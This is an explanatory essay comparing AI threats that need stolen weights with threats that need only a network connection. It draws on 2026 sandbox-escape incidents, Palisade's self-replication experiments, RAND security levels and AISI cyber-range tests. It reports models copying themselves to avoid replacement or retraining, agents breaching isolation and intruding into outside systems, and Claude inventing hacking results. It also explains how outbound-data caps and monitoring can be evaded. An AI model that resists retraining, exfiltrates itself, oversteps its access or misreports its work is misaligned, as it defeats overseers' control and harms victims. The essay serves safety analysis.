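# AI threats that need stolen weights and AI threats that need only a connection

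## What does it mean for an AI to act from inside a lab?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, keep those models on servers they control and let staff and customers use them over a network. A model on such a server can do harm in two ways, which call for different defences. Someone can copy its weights, the numbers that make it up, onto a computer outside the developer's control. Or the model can stay on the server and cause harm remotely, by sending commands and messages over the same networks people use to reach it.

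Real cases of harm at a distance emerged in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. It reports that Claude did not copy itself out in any of them. The easiest way to see how this kind of intrusion works is to separate an AI agent into its parts and follow one of its actions.

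### From the model's output to a distant computer

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the results. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Nobody needs to steal these weights, and nobody can recall them after release.

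Inference means running a model on hardware to produce output, and it doesn't change the weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a boundary between models and systems, counts weights as part of the model because they change during development and usually stay fixed after deployment. The prompt, the text that goes in, is an input and lies outside the model. An agent can therefore take in and produce text for a week, and the file of weights will normally stay the same.

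An agent is a model that runs in a loop, so that it can take an action, see the result and continue. Suppose a programmer at a lab asks an agent to fix a bug, and the fix needs a software component from a public server in another country. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines its standing instructions, the programmer's request and a list of the available tools into one text. It passes this text to the chips that hold the weights. Inference produces more text, in this case a short line in a set format that names a tool and gives a command to fetch the component. Nothing outside the lab has changed yet, because the output is only text and has no effect until a program acts on it.

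The scaffold picks up the model's tool request. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists the scaffold's main parts: the fixed instructions, the code that recognises a tool request and routes it to the right handler, and the code that extracts a final answer from the model's response. In the example, the handler runs the command on a machine, which opens a connection to the distant server, and the server sends the component. The scaffold adds the result to the text and the loop starts again.

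The network connection is an effector, which is anything through which a model's output changes the world. A password, money or a person who reads the model's messages can also be an effector, so even a chatbot without tools has one. A model's reach is all the effectors available to it, whether or not anyone permitted them. Reach depends heavily on the scaffold, which stands between the model and its surroundings, and this is one reason tests of a bare model can mislead. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to written questions are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent, because the scaffold changes its inputs, outputs and interactions.

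An AI acts from inside a lab when it runs on the lab's hardware but affects computers elsewhere. Those computers receive only its commands, which may not show where the model is running. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could not yet tell whether a company's hosted model or a freely downloadable one had driven the intrusion.

### Parts in different organisations

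In the example, a single company owned everything up to the public server. In safety testing, the parts are often divided between organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes testing software called Inspect. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how Inspect arranges the parts. Inference happens in one place and the scaffold runs in another. At the model's request, the scaffold sends commands into a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. An outside tester can therefore keep the scaffold and the sandbox on its own machines while the developer runs the model, and the two organisations exchange text.

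This layout makes it easy to overestimate how well a sandbox contains a model. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for the feature, cautions that switching off a sandbox's network affects only the processes inside it. The scaffold and the model provider keep their connections, and a web search tool that runs outside the sandbox keeps working. Each of these can be an outbound channel, a path by which a model's output leaves the environment meant to contain it.

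When different organisations run different parts of a system, responsibility is divided among them. In the incidents that Anthropic found, Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, a testing company called Irregular supplied the environment, and Claude entered systems belonging to three other organisations. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but the environment had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company knew, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic later put the number of incidents at four, all in tests built by Irregular.

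### Four situations

An AI's permission to run, its permission to use a channel, and the location of its weights are separate matters. There are four situations to distinguish.

An AI agent can misuse access it was deliberately given. The human parallel is insider risk, the danger that someone with authorised access uses it, knowingly or not, to do harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, for a total of 19 actions. AISI pointed out that no agent had escaped its sandbox. One agent also left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used. Accounts, stolen passwords, code or notes that still work can outlast the run that produced them, so stopping the model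 does not necessarily end the threat.

An AI agent that has permission to run inside a lab can gain a connection that its operators had denied it. At OpenAI, agents had permission to run and attempt a test, but not to go online. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

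The Anthropic incidents fall between these two situations. Anthropic had denied Claude internet access only in words. The connection was open, and Claude broke no barrier to use it. Anthropic stresses this difference from the OpenAI case, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes access through a misconfiguration from the access that AISI gave deliberately. These distinctions matter for assigning blame and judging the model's conduct. They matter less for judging what it could have done, because a prompt may change what a model attempts but doesn't limit what it can reach.

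An unpermitted copy of an AI can run on the lab's own servers. The weights may never move, because the copy can be an extra, unapproved run of weights the lab already stores there. An AI agent with access to the weights and spare computing power could start one, and so could an employee or an outside hacker.

Finally, stolen weights can run on hardware the developer does not control. Copying them there without authorisation is called exfiltration, or self-exfiltration when the model does it itself. The new holder can retrain the model to remove its safety training and run it without the developer's monitoring. The developer also cannot shut the stolen copy down. When inference happens on the lab's own machines, the lab can turn those machines off as a last resort, whatever the agent has been doing through its channels.

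An agent that gains a forbidden channel might use it to send the weights out, and a hidden copy on the lab's servers might look for such a channel.

### Where rogue deployments fit

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris proposed an influential way to divide up the same threats in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a post for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even when they may be untrustworthy. The post sorts AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment, defined as "a deployment of your model where the safety measures are absent". Safety measures are whatever the developer applies to every use of the model, such as monitoring and the security around the weights. A catastrophe is an unacceptable end result, such as an AI or a human adversary amassing power or starting a war. An escape from the data centre is not in itself a catastrophe under this definition.

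A catastrophe with a rogue deployment happens in two steps. First, something goes wrong while the safety measures are in place, and the model ends up running without them. Then the unguarded model causes the catastrophe. In a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, the measures stay in place throughout but fail to catch what is happening. Shlegeris's examples of this second kind include a widely used model that slowly shifts public opinion, and a model that sabotages safety research so that its developers wrongly believe later models are safe.

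The line is drawn here because causing a catastrophe should take a great many actions, at least for models that are not far beyond human ability, while starting a rogue deployment may take very few. Each action gives the safety measures another chance to catch the model, but once a rogue deployment has started, the model can do the long, suspicious part of the work unobserved. Shlegeris therefore wants a developer's safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, to have two parts, one showing that the model will not directly cause a catastrophe while the safety measures are in place, and the other showing that no rogue deployment will start while they are.

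Three of the four situations fit this scheme well. A stolen copy running elsewhere is an external rogue deployment. An unpermitted copy on the lab's servers is an internal one, which Shlegeris suspected might be the bigger problem. Harm by a permitted agent through a permitted channel involves no rogue deployment. The agent that gains a denied channel is harder to classify. It has lost its isolation, which was a safety measure, but the operators started it, know it is running and may still be recording everything it does. Safety measures can be partly absent, and the 2024 definition gives no threshold for how much must be missing before a deployment counts as rogue.

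The wording is even harder to apply to tests of dangerous abilities. AISI and Anthropic ran their hacking exercises with the usual protective filters switched off to measure what the models could do. Read literally, the wording comes close to covering these exercises as deployments without safety measures, though everyone concerned had approved them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids this difficulty with a different test. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". By this definition, neither the AISI agents nor the OpenAI agents were rogue deployments at the outset, whatever they went on to do. But the definition is less clear when an employee skips the safety steps out of laziness, which creates a rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense even though a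 human plainly knows about it.

The argument about effort also has limits. Shlegeris conceded that a few well-placed actions might be enough to corrupt the training of a successor model. And taking many actions raises the chance of detection only if somebody is looking. The earliest incidents that Anthropic reported date from April 2026, but the company didn't find them until 24 July, after going back through its records. None of the reported incidents was close to a catastrophe. In the most serious, Claude obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data, without a rogue deployment or stolen weights.

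### How much data has to leave

Threats that need stolen weights require moving far more data out of the lab than threats that need only a connection. Shlegeris thought that exfiltration might therefore be easy to detect, for example by limiting how much anyone can upload from the data centre.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a 1-terabyte file. Sending that file at 1 megabyte a second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. For the remote case, the Hugging Face intrusion gives a realistic number of actions, roughly 17,600 by Hugging Face's forensic count, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If each action needs 5 kilobytes of outgoing text, the total is 88 megabytes, which takes 88 seconds to send at the same speed. All of these figures except the number of actions are illustrative,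 and the table varies two of them.

| What leaves the lab | Total size | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | about 11.6 days |
| 120 billion weights, 1 byte each | 120 gigabytes | about 33 hours |
| 17,600 actions, 50 kilobytes each | 880 megabytes | about 15 minutes |
| 17,600 actions, 5 kilobytes each | 88 megabytes | 88 seconds |

In the main example, the weights are about 11,000 times as large as the commands. Even the smaller model's weights are well over a hundred times as large as the higher estimate for the commands. Real commands would also be spread out over time. Hugging Face said much of the intruder's movement through its systems happened over a weekend, and 88 megabytes of commands spread over 48 hours would average about 500 bytes a second.

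Suppose the lab caps outgoing data at 1 gigabyte a day. Copying out the trillion-weight model would take 1,000 days, leaving ample time for someone to notice. The 17,600 actions total only 88 megabytes, so they would fit within the first day's allowance. The cap would not limit the replies, which are incoming data. An agent that steals files from a distant company can also have them sent directly from that company's machines to a third location, bypassing the lab. A limit on data volume can therefore protect weights while barely hindering remote action. A cap tight enough to restrict those 88 megabytes would mostly stop legitimate work, since the commands an agent sends to fix a bug are about the same size as those it sends to break into a server.

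## What would an AI need to leave with its weights?

Before a stolen copy can do harm, the thief has to be able to read the weight files and get a terabyte of them past a limit on outgoing data to a computer outside the developer's control. That computer needs enough specialised chips to run the model, and somebody has to pay for them. The copy also has to keep running once the developer, the police or the company that rents out the chips starts looking for it.

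Reading and moving the files are obstacles for any thief, human or AI, but a well-equipped human has little left to do after that. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, anyone who holds the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture to abuse the model. The architecture is the way the model's parts fit together, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights. An intelligence agency already has computers and a budget, and it doesn't need to hide the copy from its own government. A criminal gang has fewer resources, but its members can open accounts, sign leases and store a disk until the search dies down.

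A model acting for itself starts without a bank account, a legal identity or a computer. It would have to get hardware and money through fraud, theft, paid work or a human helper. It would also have to plan the theft of its weights on the developer's machines, where the developer may be recording its output. And it would need some tendency to leave, which nobody can take for granted.

Breaking out of a sandbox doesn't bring an agent much closer to its weights. In *But have the weights left the server* (2026), an online debate that followed the Hugging Face incident, one participant quoted Buck Shlegeris's view that inference, the scaffold and the agent's commands almost surely run on logically different computers. An agent that takes over the machine where its commands run would still have to break into the inference servers, which labs guard far more closely. The original poster agreed that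 a theft was unlikely, but wanted OpenAI to show, after this and every later escape, that no copy of the weights had left. That seems reasonable, since outsiders can only guess how OpenAI arranges its machines.

### Leike's argument and the evidence since

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the classic case for worrying about this in a 2023 post, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. Leike held that the key question about a possibly misaligned model was whether it could steal its own weights. A developer controls a model if the developer can shut it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. This control limits the damage from a mistake, because the developer can stop the model after noticing the problem. Leike's rule of thumb for the near future was that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's own servers. Losing control is probably permanent, since copies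 are easy to make and hard to track down.

Once a model can leave, only its own inclinations keep it in place. The developer then has to show that the model is aligned well enough not to make a serious attempt. Leike saw three ways out: persuading an employee, tricking one, or finding flaws in the lab's systems. The skills needed to survive outside seemed less urgent to him, because far more people have them than could steal a model from a well-defended lab.

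Later experiments have tested whether models will try to take their weights and whether they can. In a 2024 test that Willison quotes in *OpenAI o1 System Card*, OpenAI's o1 model found memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement. It tried to copy its supposed weights over the new model in 2% of cases. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with much higher rates. Researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, and the model then tried to take its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a control condition. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. The recorded attempts come mostly from tests in which experimenters gave the model both a reason to leave and an opportunity.

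The evidence on ability is clearer. AISI's measure of self-replication skill rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In another 2025 experiment, a small open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts when researchers gave it direct access to the target machine. But nobody had yet shown a model breaking into a machine and then installing itself there.

### Copying a model onto a hacked machine

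Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They placed an agent in one environment on a server and a web application with a deliberate security flaw in another. In a single prompt, they told the agent to break into the second environment and install a working copy of a model there, along with its scaffold. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, using four common kinds of flaw.

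The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents can't do that because they reach their models over a network and don't have the files, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results therefore measure skill at breaking in and setting up a model, but not whether they could obtain their own weights.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
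|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 6 (16%) |
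| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 29 (81%) |

These percentages leave out refusals, which were common for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15% when refusals are included.

Nearly all of the Claude models' improvement over nine months was in moving and installing the model, the part Leike had expected to be easier. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and got a copy working in 29. The comparison is a little unfair to Leike, who had in mind an AI breaking out of a defended lab, while these tests involved breaking into a weak web application.

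Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. The researchers had set up each target in advance and ended the experiment at that point. In the more controlled version, with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell to 9% at the second target and 6% at the third.

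These conditions differed greatly from those at a guarded frontier lab. The agent could read the files containing the weights and faced no limit on outgoing data. It also knew the address of a target that already had suitable chips. Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection of real systems. They think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with the right chips would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The Qwen3.5-122B file was about 119 gigabytes, while a frontier model's weights can take up several terabytes.

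But the weakness of the targets has become less reassuring since May 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by September, OpenAI's Astra had reached the company's highest level of concern about hacking ability. OpenAI reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Stopping such a model from taking its weights depends heavily on how well the lab protects the files.

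### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed a five-level scale for the protection of model weights, based on interviews with more than 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to attack a lab. Each level corresponds to a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and a log of who used them |
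| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of every copy |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights; eight independent layers |

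Systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop their attackers, while a level 5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 unachievable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Work on it has begun, and a first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026.

The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and little burden in practice, while others thought them ineffective and extremely damaging to legitimate work.

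RAND wrote its security levels with human attackers in mind. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also applies them to self-exfiltration, and says that they were not specifically designed for it but are the most useful reference available. An AI agent working inside a lab most resembles an insider, and RAND's levels don't cover insiders until level 3, so a lab could fully meet level 2 and still have no particular defence against its own model.

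### What the labs say about their own security

Leading labs in 2026 tend to describe the attackers they plan for or the measures they take, and seldom rate their security on RAND's scale. Anthropic, the most explicit of them, says in its February 2026 risk report that it protects its stronger models against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. That claim excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last category covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Employees with such access are among the people best placed to steal the weights, and an AI agent that maintained those systems would be in much the same position.

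The company's main controls include limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and a ban on unapproved software on staff devices. These limits remained in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the next edition, reports the company's statement that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop the most capable state attackers. The published version withholds caveats on six of the ten controls it lists.

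*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputes even the narrower claim. It points out that a promise to withstand corporate spies must cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic sells Claude through those companies' cloud services, so their staff may be unusually close to the hardware.

Google recommends security levels for the whole industry but doesn't say which level it meets. For models that give substantial help with severe cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, it recommends "2+", which is level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities. It says its actual security may often exceed these minimums.

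Anthropic also names level 4 in its advice to the industry, as the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. OpenAI tightened security as it prepared Astra. According to Campus Technology, the changes included stronger protection of weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an outside assessment, estimates that the leading labs are at about level 3, though it credits Anthropic with some measures at or near level 4. If the estimate is right, a criminal gang would probably fail to steal a frontier model, but a determined state might well succeed. Nobody has published a realistic test of a highly capable model trying to steal its own weights, so it is uncertain where between those two it would fall.

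### What it costs to run one copy

The 122-billion-weight model in the Palisade experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly one byte per weight. It ran on two Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Air and colleagues put the rent for the pair at $5 to $8 an hour in May 2026.

Thirteen H100s could barely hold the 1,000 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model, and inference also needs memory for the text the model is processing. Sixteen chips, or two ordinary eight-chip servers, provide 1,280 gigabytes. At $2.50 to $4 per chip per hour, they cost $40 to $64 an hour, or about $29,000 to $47,000 for a 730-hour month.

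Storing each weight in two bytes would double the number of chips and the cost. Using half a byte would halve both, usually with some loss of quality. Chips newer than the H100 hold more memory, so a copy needs fewer of them, but each costs more to rent. A reasonable estimate is therefore tens of thousands of dollars a month for one copy, which can serve many agents at once.

A state or a large company could easily afford this. A model on its own would have to find the money every month and depend on a cloud company that could cut it off at any time. Hijacking hardware would avoid the bill, but only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have suitable chips, and fewer still have sixteen that can work together. The hardware's owner would also have good reason to investigate the lost capacity.

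Smaller models need less hardware. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. Each replication in the Palisade experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry figure that Air and colleagues cite. A small model could make many copies in those 10 days if it kept finding machines to run on. A trillion-weight model would be more capable, but finding hardware for it would be much harder.

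### What a stolen copy lacks

A stolen model can no longer use its developer's computing power. Running a model takes far less hardware than training a better one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The GPT-4 figure is enough to rent the sixteen chips in the estimate above for more than a century.

The copy also leaves behind the lab's scaffolds, internal software and training data, and the staff who keep everything working. Google expects AI research to speed up through "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It treats this as a reason not to demand the most expensive security for models that only accelerate research.

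Finally, the thief doesn't get the next model the developer trains. Leike expected an escaped model to fall behind for this reason. It might earn enough to cover its computing bills, quite possibly through crime, and somebody else might steal it in turn. Leike thought this could do a lot of harm without necessarily being catastrophic.

That forecast applies better to a model acting alone than to a state that has stolen one. A state with large data centres can supply the missing computing power and build its own tools. It may also start with a better model than the public has, because labs use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They warn that a thief could use a stolen model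 for AI research. If the model were good enough at that work, the thief might not need the developer's next model.

An escaping agent might also do without its own weights. Air and colleagues suggest that it could switch to a different model, one easier to run. Opus 4.6 did something similar under instruction when it installed Qwen's weights on the machines it had hacked. Whether it would still be the same AI after switching is a philosophical question, but an agent running on a weaker model could still pursue the original's goals, if less skilfully.

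### Models with published weights

Escape is not an issue for open-weight models, because anyone can download them. Leike described them as "already exfiltrated with their release", and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. A leak has much the same effect as a release. In 2024, RAND counted one leading model, or perhaps two, that had already leaked beyond recall. The reported leaks were of a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

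Publishing a model's weights removes the first two obstacles, reading the files and moving them out, for both humans and AI agents. They still need hardware, money and a way to stay in operation, but the developer controls none of these. Publication by one company can also weaken the case for another to keep its weights secret. Google, for example, allows for lower security than it otherwise recommends when public models with weaker protection can already do much the same things.

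In a minority of the successful runs, the Palisade agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. It had worked out, without prompting, that the same model was available there.

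## Which catastrophes need only an outbound channel?

An AI that stays on its developer's servers avoids most of the problems a stolen copy would face, because the developer supplies the chips, pays for the electricity and repairs whatever breaks. But the developer can also switch the AI off. How much protection that gives depends on what the AI has been doing through its outbound channels and how much of that activity would continue without it.

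The answer also depends on how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses a lower bar than Redwood Research's examples of seized power and war. In it, six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They counted a single incident as severe if it cost more than $1 billion, killed 100 to 1,000 people or caused thousands of casualties. Some of the scenarios below could plausibly meet that standard but fall far short of seized power or war.

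| Scenario | Access it needs | If inference stops | Residue | What would make it catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into outside systems | A network connection, or a customer who passes on commands | The AI's part in the attack ends | Accounts, stolen passwords and data, running programs | Lasting control of systems that many people depend on |
| Getting money and paying people | A connection and an account that can send money | New payments stop, but people already hired can carry on | Money, contracts, goods, people with instructions | Buying something very dangerous, or a great deal of influence |
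| Deceiving or persuading individuals | A reader | The messages stop | Beliefs, and decisions based on them | A very powerful reader, or a very large number of readers |
| Directing other AI systems elsewhere | A connection, plus a login, money or a machine | The other systems can keep running | Active agents with standing instructions | Agents that can finish the work alone |
| Sabotage of the lab's research | The ability to change data, code or test results | No new sabotage, but the changes stay | Altered code and data, and models trained with them | A flawed successor that the lab trusts and uses widely |

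### Breaking into outside systems

An AI can break into a distant system without an internet connection of its own. Its replies to customers leave the lab as part of the normal service, and a customer's software can turn those replies into commands. Cutting the lab's research machines off from the internet would not block this route.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented example. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a campaign by a group of hackers it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. They were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers didn't need Claude's weights because they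 used the model as customers and connected it to a scaffold they had built.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a system to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way into a target, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking and sorting the contents of a database, while the human work took five to twenty minutes. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations a second.

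Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The hackers had also misled Claude about the purpose of the work. The campaign is good evidence that a hosted model can do most of the work of an intrusion when people direct it, but it is weak evidence about whether a model would start one by itself. The figures all come from Anthropic, which could see only how the hackers used Claude.

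Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. A ban ended Claude's part in the attack but couldn't undo what the hackers had already gained. They appear to have handed lasting access to some victims' systems to other teams, who could continue without Claude.

Other attackers have since adopted the same method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity by suspected state groups, criminals and lone individuals that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it. The cyberattacks in the report all used Claude Haiku,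 Sonnet or Opus, and none used the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

### A test without human direction

People set the goals and approved key decisions in the 2025 campaign. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, working from a single instruction, compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier networks, but left none into Zero Energy.

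The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and that AISI told them only that goal. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, while an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Both successful models carried out original security research and built or repaired their own tools, something AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

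AISI spent five months building the network and had expected it to remain difficult for much longer. The GPT-6.2 Astra test ran from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It was only in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended network.

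The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
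- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. That probably gave the models fewer ways in, though it also left them less to search. The models had no internet access during the test.

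Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) identifies the main gap in the evidence, which is that the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage on a live network. A catastrophe would require all three. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a better scaffold might improve them. It also thinks they support OpenAI's decision to place both models at the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, one of the two ways a model can reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

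The two cases make it hard to argue that a hosted AI lacks the skill to break into a company, but causing a catastrophe is much harder. In one of the 2026 cases, attackers using Claude reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. That is a serious crime, but the airline can still fly. A catastrophic intrusion would have to disable an essential service, such as electricity or payments, and keep it disabled while the owners tried to restore it.

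### Money, people and other AI systems

Some harms require more than an AI can do by typing commands, but money can buy the rest or people can supply it. An AI that stays in the lab has a financial advantage over an escaped copy because its developer pays for its inference, so it could spend any money it obtained on other things.

Even small sums can buy a lot of AI work. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. The $2,000 reward would pay for almost twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. But an AI would need an account to receive money, and opening one usually requires a legal identity. It would have to use somebody else's, or already have permission to spend its employer's money.

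If the developer stopped the AI, a person it had hired could continue until the job was done or the money ran out, perhaps without ever learning who the client was. A bank can freeze the remaining funds, and the police can trace goods and question people. Most of what the AI leaves behind is therefore easier to deal with than a hidden program on a stranger's computer. The scenario becomes catastrophic if the money buys something very dangerous, or if it pays enough people for long enough to give the AI real political or economic power. But sales of dangerous materials are restricted, and an organisation with thousands of paid workers is hard to hide.

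Persuasion requires less access than any other way an AI could cause harm outside the lab. A chatbot with no tools can still mislead the person who reads its answers. Once that person has acted on a false belief, stopping the chatbot does not undo the action or correct the belief. The scale of the harm depends mainly on who the reader is. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that writes analyses for an intelligence agency and introduces carefully chosen errors until the agency recommends a foolish war. Such an AI would need the trust of only a few readers. An AI writing to strangers would have to persuade far more people, many of whom would ignore or report it.

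An AI could also use other AI systems on computers that its developer doesn't control. This is the closest it could come to escaping without moving its own weights. The AI could install an open-weight model on a hacked machine, as Claude did in the Palisade Research experiment, or use a service that is already running. In the ShinyHunters cases, attackers stole a key that gave a victim's staff access to an AI service, then used the service against other organisations for about three weeks.

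When the lab stops the first AI, the AIs it started can keep running. The company that hosts them can shut them down once it finds out about them, but that may take some time if they run on hijacked hardware. How dangerous they are depends on what they can do without the first AI. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's August 2026 estimate that the best open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones. An attempt cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

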